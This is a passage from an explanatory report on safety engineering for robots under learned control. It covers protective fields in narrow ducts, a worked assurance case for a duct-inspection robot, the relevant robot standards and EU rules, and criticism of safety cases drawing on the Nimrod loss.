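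### Walls inside the protective field

A safety scanner stops the robot when it detects anything inside a set area, the protective field. The field has to be as long as the stopping distance plus an allowance for measurement error. The field is usually empty on an open factory floor, but in a duct the walls may always be inside it.

Suppose a wheeled robot 30 cm wide drives through a duct 40 cm wide, with 5 cm of clearance on each side. If the allowance is 10 cm all round, the field extends 5 cm into both walls and the robot is never allowed to move.

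Many scanners can store several fields and switch between them, for example according to speed. In a straight duct, engineers could select a field exactly as wide as the robot, giving up the allowance at the sides. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the field would reach 55 cm ahead at 1 m/s. If the robot turned by 4 degrees, a corner of the field would touch the wall and the scanner would stop the robot. At 0.2 m/s, the field would reach only 15 cm ahead, and the robot could turn by about 8 degrees before this happened. The robot's body would not touch the wall until it had turned by 16 degrees.

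Slowing down helps less at a bend. The robot and its 15 cm field together form a rectangle 30 cm wide and 55 cm long, but the longest rectangle of that width that fits round a right-angle bend in this duct is 53 cm. The scanner would therefore stop the robot in the bend, although the robot alone fits through. To pass without being stopped, the robot would have to steer perfectly and slow to about 0.13 metres per second, because a lower speed shortens the stopping distance but not the 10 cm allowance.

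Switching between fields also adds a way for the system to fail. A robot that switches by speed can get its speed from safety-rated wheel sensors, but one that switches by location, such as to a smaller field at a known bend, makes its position estimate part of the safety function, and that estimate can drift. In a warehouse aisle, a field narrow enough to exclude the shelves may also fail to detect a person who steps out beside the vehicle. The operator then has to keep people out of the aisle or protect them another way.

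Other conventional functions work better in a duct. A rated speed limiter does not need to detect the wall, and a current cut-off protects the battery wherever the robot is. If nobody can be inside the duct, engineers may not need a scanner to protect people. They can then allow gentle contact and guard against the remaining harms, such as fire, a torn lining or an injury during retrieval.

### Relying on the learned part

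A stopping function can't get a robot out of a duct, so any argument that the robot rarely jams has to rely partly on the learned policy.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that the European machinery standards of the time did not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behavior. Under these functional-safety standards, engineers determine how reliable a function has to be, then apply the measures against software faults required for that level. These measures fit learned control badly because, for example, a code review would not reveal mistakes that come from the policy's weights. The paper proposes that engineers instead use an assurance case, another name for a safety case, to argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular machine. They can then use network proofs, monitors and statistical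 tests, but a reviewer has to judge each argument individually.

### A case for a duct-inspection robot

A duct robot can use both routes. Suppose the wheeled robot in the last example weighs 3 kg, drives at no more than 0.2 metres per second, has bumpers at both ends and trails a cable by which an operator can pull it out. The engineers make this top claim:

*In the hospital group's ventilation ducts that are 40 to 60 cm wide, with at most two right-angle bends between the robot and its entry hatch, the robot does not start a fire, tear the lining or injure anyone, and at most one run in 1,000 ends with someone having to cut the duct open.*

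They then split the claim by hazard:

| Hazard | Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | A crash or jam cannot ignite the battery | Rated current and temperature cut-off, crush tests | Damage to the lead between battery and cut-off |
| Torn lining | Contact at up to 0.2 m/s does no damage | Rated speed limiter, impact tests on lining samples | Old lining may be weaker than the samples |
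| Jam | At most 1% of runs end with the robot stuck | One run in each of 300 randomly chosen ducts, without a jam | The ducts that most need inspection may be worse |
| Failed retrieval | The cable frees the robot in at least 90% of jams | 29 staged jams, all freed by the cable | Real jams may catch the cable too |
| Injury during retrieval | Staff can cut open a duct without injury | Written rescue plan, practice with the maintenance team | Staff may skip steps under time pressure |

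The claims about fire and lining do not depend on the learned policy, so their tests remain valid if the engineers retrain it, but the 300 runs have to start again. The engineers could also support the claim about jams with a proof that the network never drives forward into a detected obstacle, or with a monitor that turns the robot back after repeated alarms, but they would still need the runs.

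The limit of two bends comes from friction on the cable. If dragging the robot takes 40 newtons and the friction coefficient is 0.3, an operator has to pull with about 103 newtons through two right-angle bends, roughly the force needed to lift 10 kg. Four bends would require about 263 newtons, which would be too much for many people, so the engineers exclude routes with more than two bends from the operating domain.

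Splitting the claim also reduces the testing needed. If 1% of runs end in a jam and the cable fails in 10% of jams, someone has to cut the duct open after 0.1% of runs. Testing that figure directly would take about 3,000 ducts without a failure, compared with 300 ducts and 29 staged jams when the two parts are tested separately. The combined claim is less certain, because each result holds with 95% confidence but both together hold with only about 90%.

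The weakest claim is that the cable will free the robot. A bracket that wedges the robot may also hook its cable, and staged jams might not include such a bracket. If the cable failed in half of all real jams, the rate could be 0.5%, five times the limit. The 300 successful runs would not show this because they included no jams. The engineers could stage jams with brackets and debris taken from old ducts. They should also record every real jam after deployment and revise the safety case if the cable fails more often than expected.

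### What current standards cover

Few robot standards fit a robot that works in confined spaces under learned control. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the cells in which they work. A3, the US trade association for automation, publishes the American version, R15.06-2025, whose first two parts adopt the ISO text. A third part, for users, was approved on 7 October 2025, according to The Robot Report. The US standards body ANSI says the new edition makes explicit the functional-safety requirements that the old one implied, and takes cybersecurity into account. These changes make it easier to specify a conventional safety function, but the standard gives no method for showing that a learned policy will get a robot out of a pipe.

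The R15.08 series is closer, because it covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, Part 2 for those who adapt robots to a site, and Part 3 for users. Part 3 completed the series in April 2026 (A3, 2026). It covers how to assess risk and manage changes to the robot's application and surroundings, which would be useful for a duct that gathers debris between inspections. However, Part 1 suits a warehouse far better than a damaged culvert. ANSI describes the 2026 edition, which repeats the 2020 text without technical changes, as intended mainly for structured and semi-structured industrial sites where people have learned to work safely with the robots.

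Under ISO 3691-4, a manufacturer of driverless trucks can let a learned policy steer as long as the rated function for detecting people can stop the truck. In an aisle with very little clearance, the problem of walls in the protective field arises again.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that can fall when their power fails, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing machines. ZDNet Korea reports that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. The standard is relevant to the four-legged robot in the narrow tunnels because cutting its power could make it fall and block the way. A hovering drone has a similar problem, but the report does not list drones among the machines covered.

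Two documents call for a safety argument instead of a particular safety function. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes both. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case for the system's whole life cycle. DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for systems that use AI, calls for claims backed by evidence. Both suit a learned policy better than fixed rules do, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

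ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published a technical report on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It distinguishes AI that takes part in a safety function from AI kept separate from it, and considers how far existing safety methods can cover a given AI technology. As a technical report, it gives guidance, not requirements. The two organisations began a further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to develop the subject.

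### European law after the 2026 changes

A wheeled inspection robot sold in the European Union would normally count as machinery, so both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act could apply to its learned policy. In July 2026, an EU package called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed how the two laws fit together. It also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready.

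| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under the AI Act for the uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery is still listed in Annex I of the AI Act, but in a part to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, so most of the high-risk duties will not apply directly to a duct robot. Instead, the European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, records and the reporting of serious incidents. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that no harmonised standards on AI were available under that regulation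 yet. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards adopted under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027 in any case.

The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behavior. The term clearly covers a component that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a policy whose weights no longer change. This uncertainty gives manufacturers another reason to follow the conventional approach of giving the policy no safety function. The regulation also requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe, which is difficult once a robot has lost its radio link in a pipe.

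A manufacturer cannot avoid the rules just by describing the policy as a convenience. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation from its definition of a safety component, unless a failure of the AI would endanger health and safety. For the robot in the worked case, the speed limiter and battery cut-off are good evidence that a steering mistake does not endanger anyone. The manufacturer of a drone that could fall on a worker after a wrong turn would have a much weaker argument.

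### Whether safety cases encourage wishful thinking

People who set out to argue that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticised safety cases in 2011 for encouraging this confirmation bias. She argued that safety engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it.

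Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can be biased under any method, and that a written argument at least gives others something to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and rename them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. The York methods also include safeguards, such as a verification plan that the developers cannot see and arguments about whether the hazard list is complete. In the delivery-vehicle example, only the verification team's targeted runs revealed a problem.

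An independent reviewer also needs the time, expertise and authority to reject the safety case, and should be explicitly asked to show that the robot is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who failed to catch its faults. For the duct robot, the reviewer could choose the last 20 test ducts and look for a bracket that catches both the robot and its cable.
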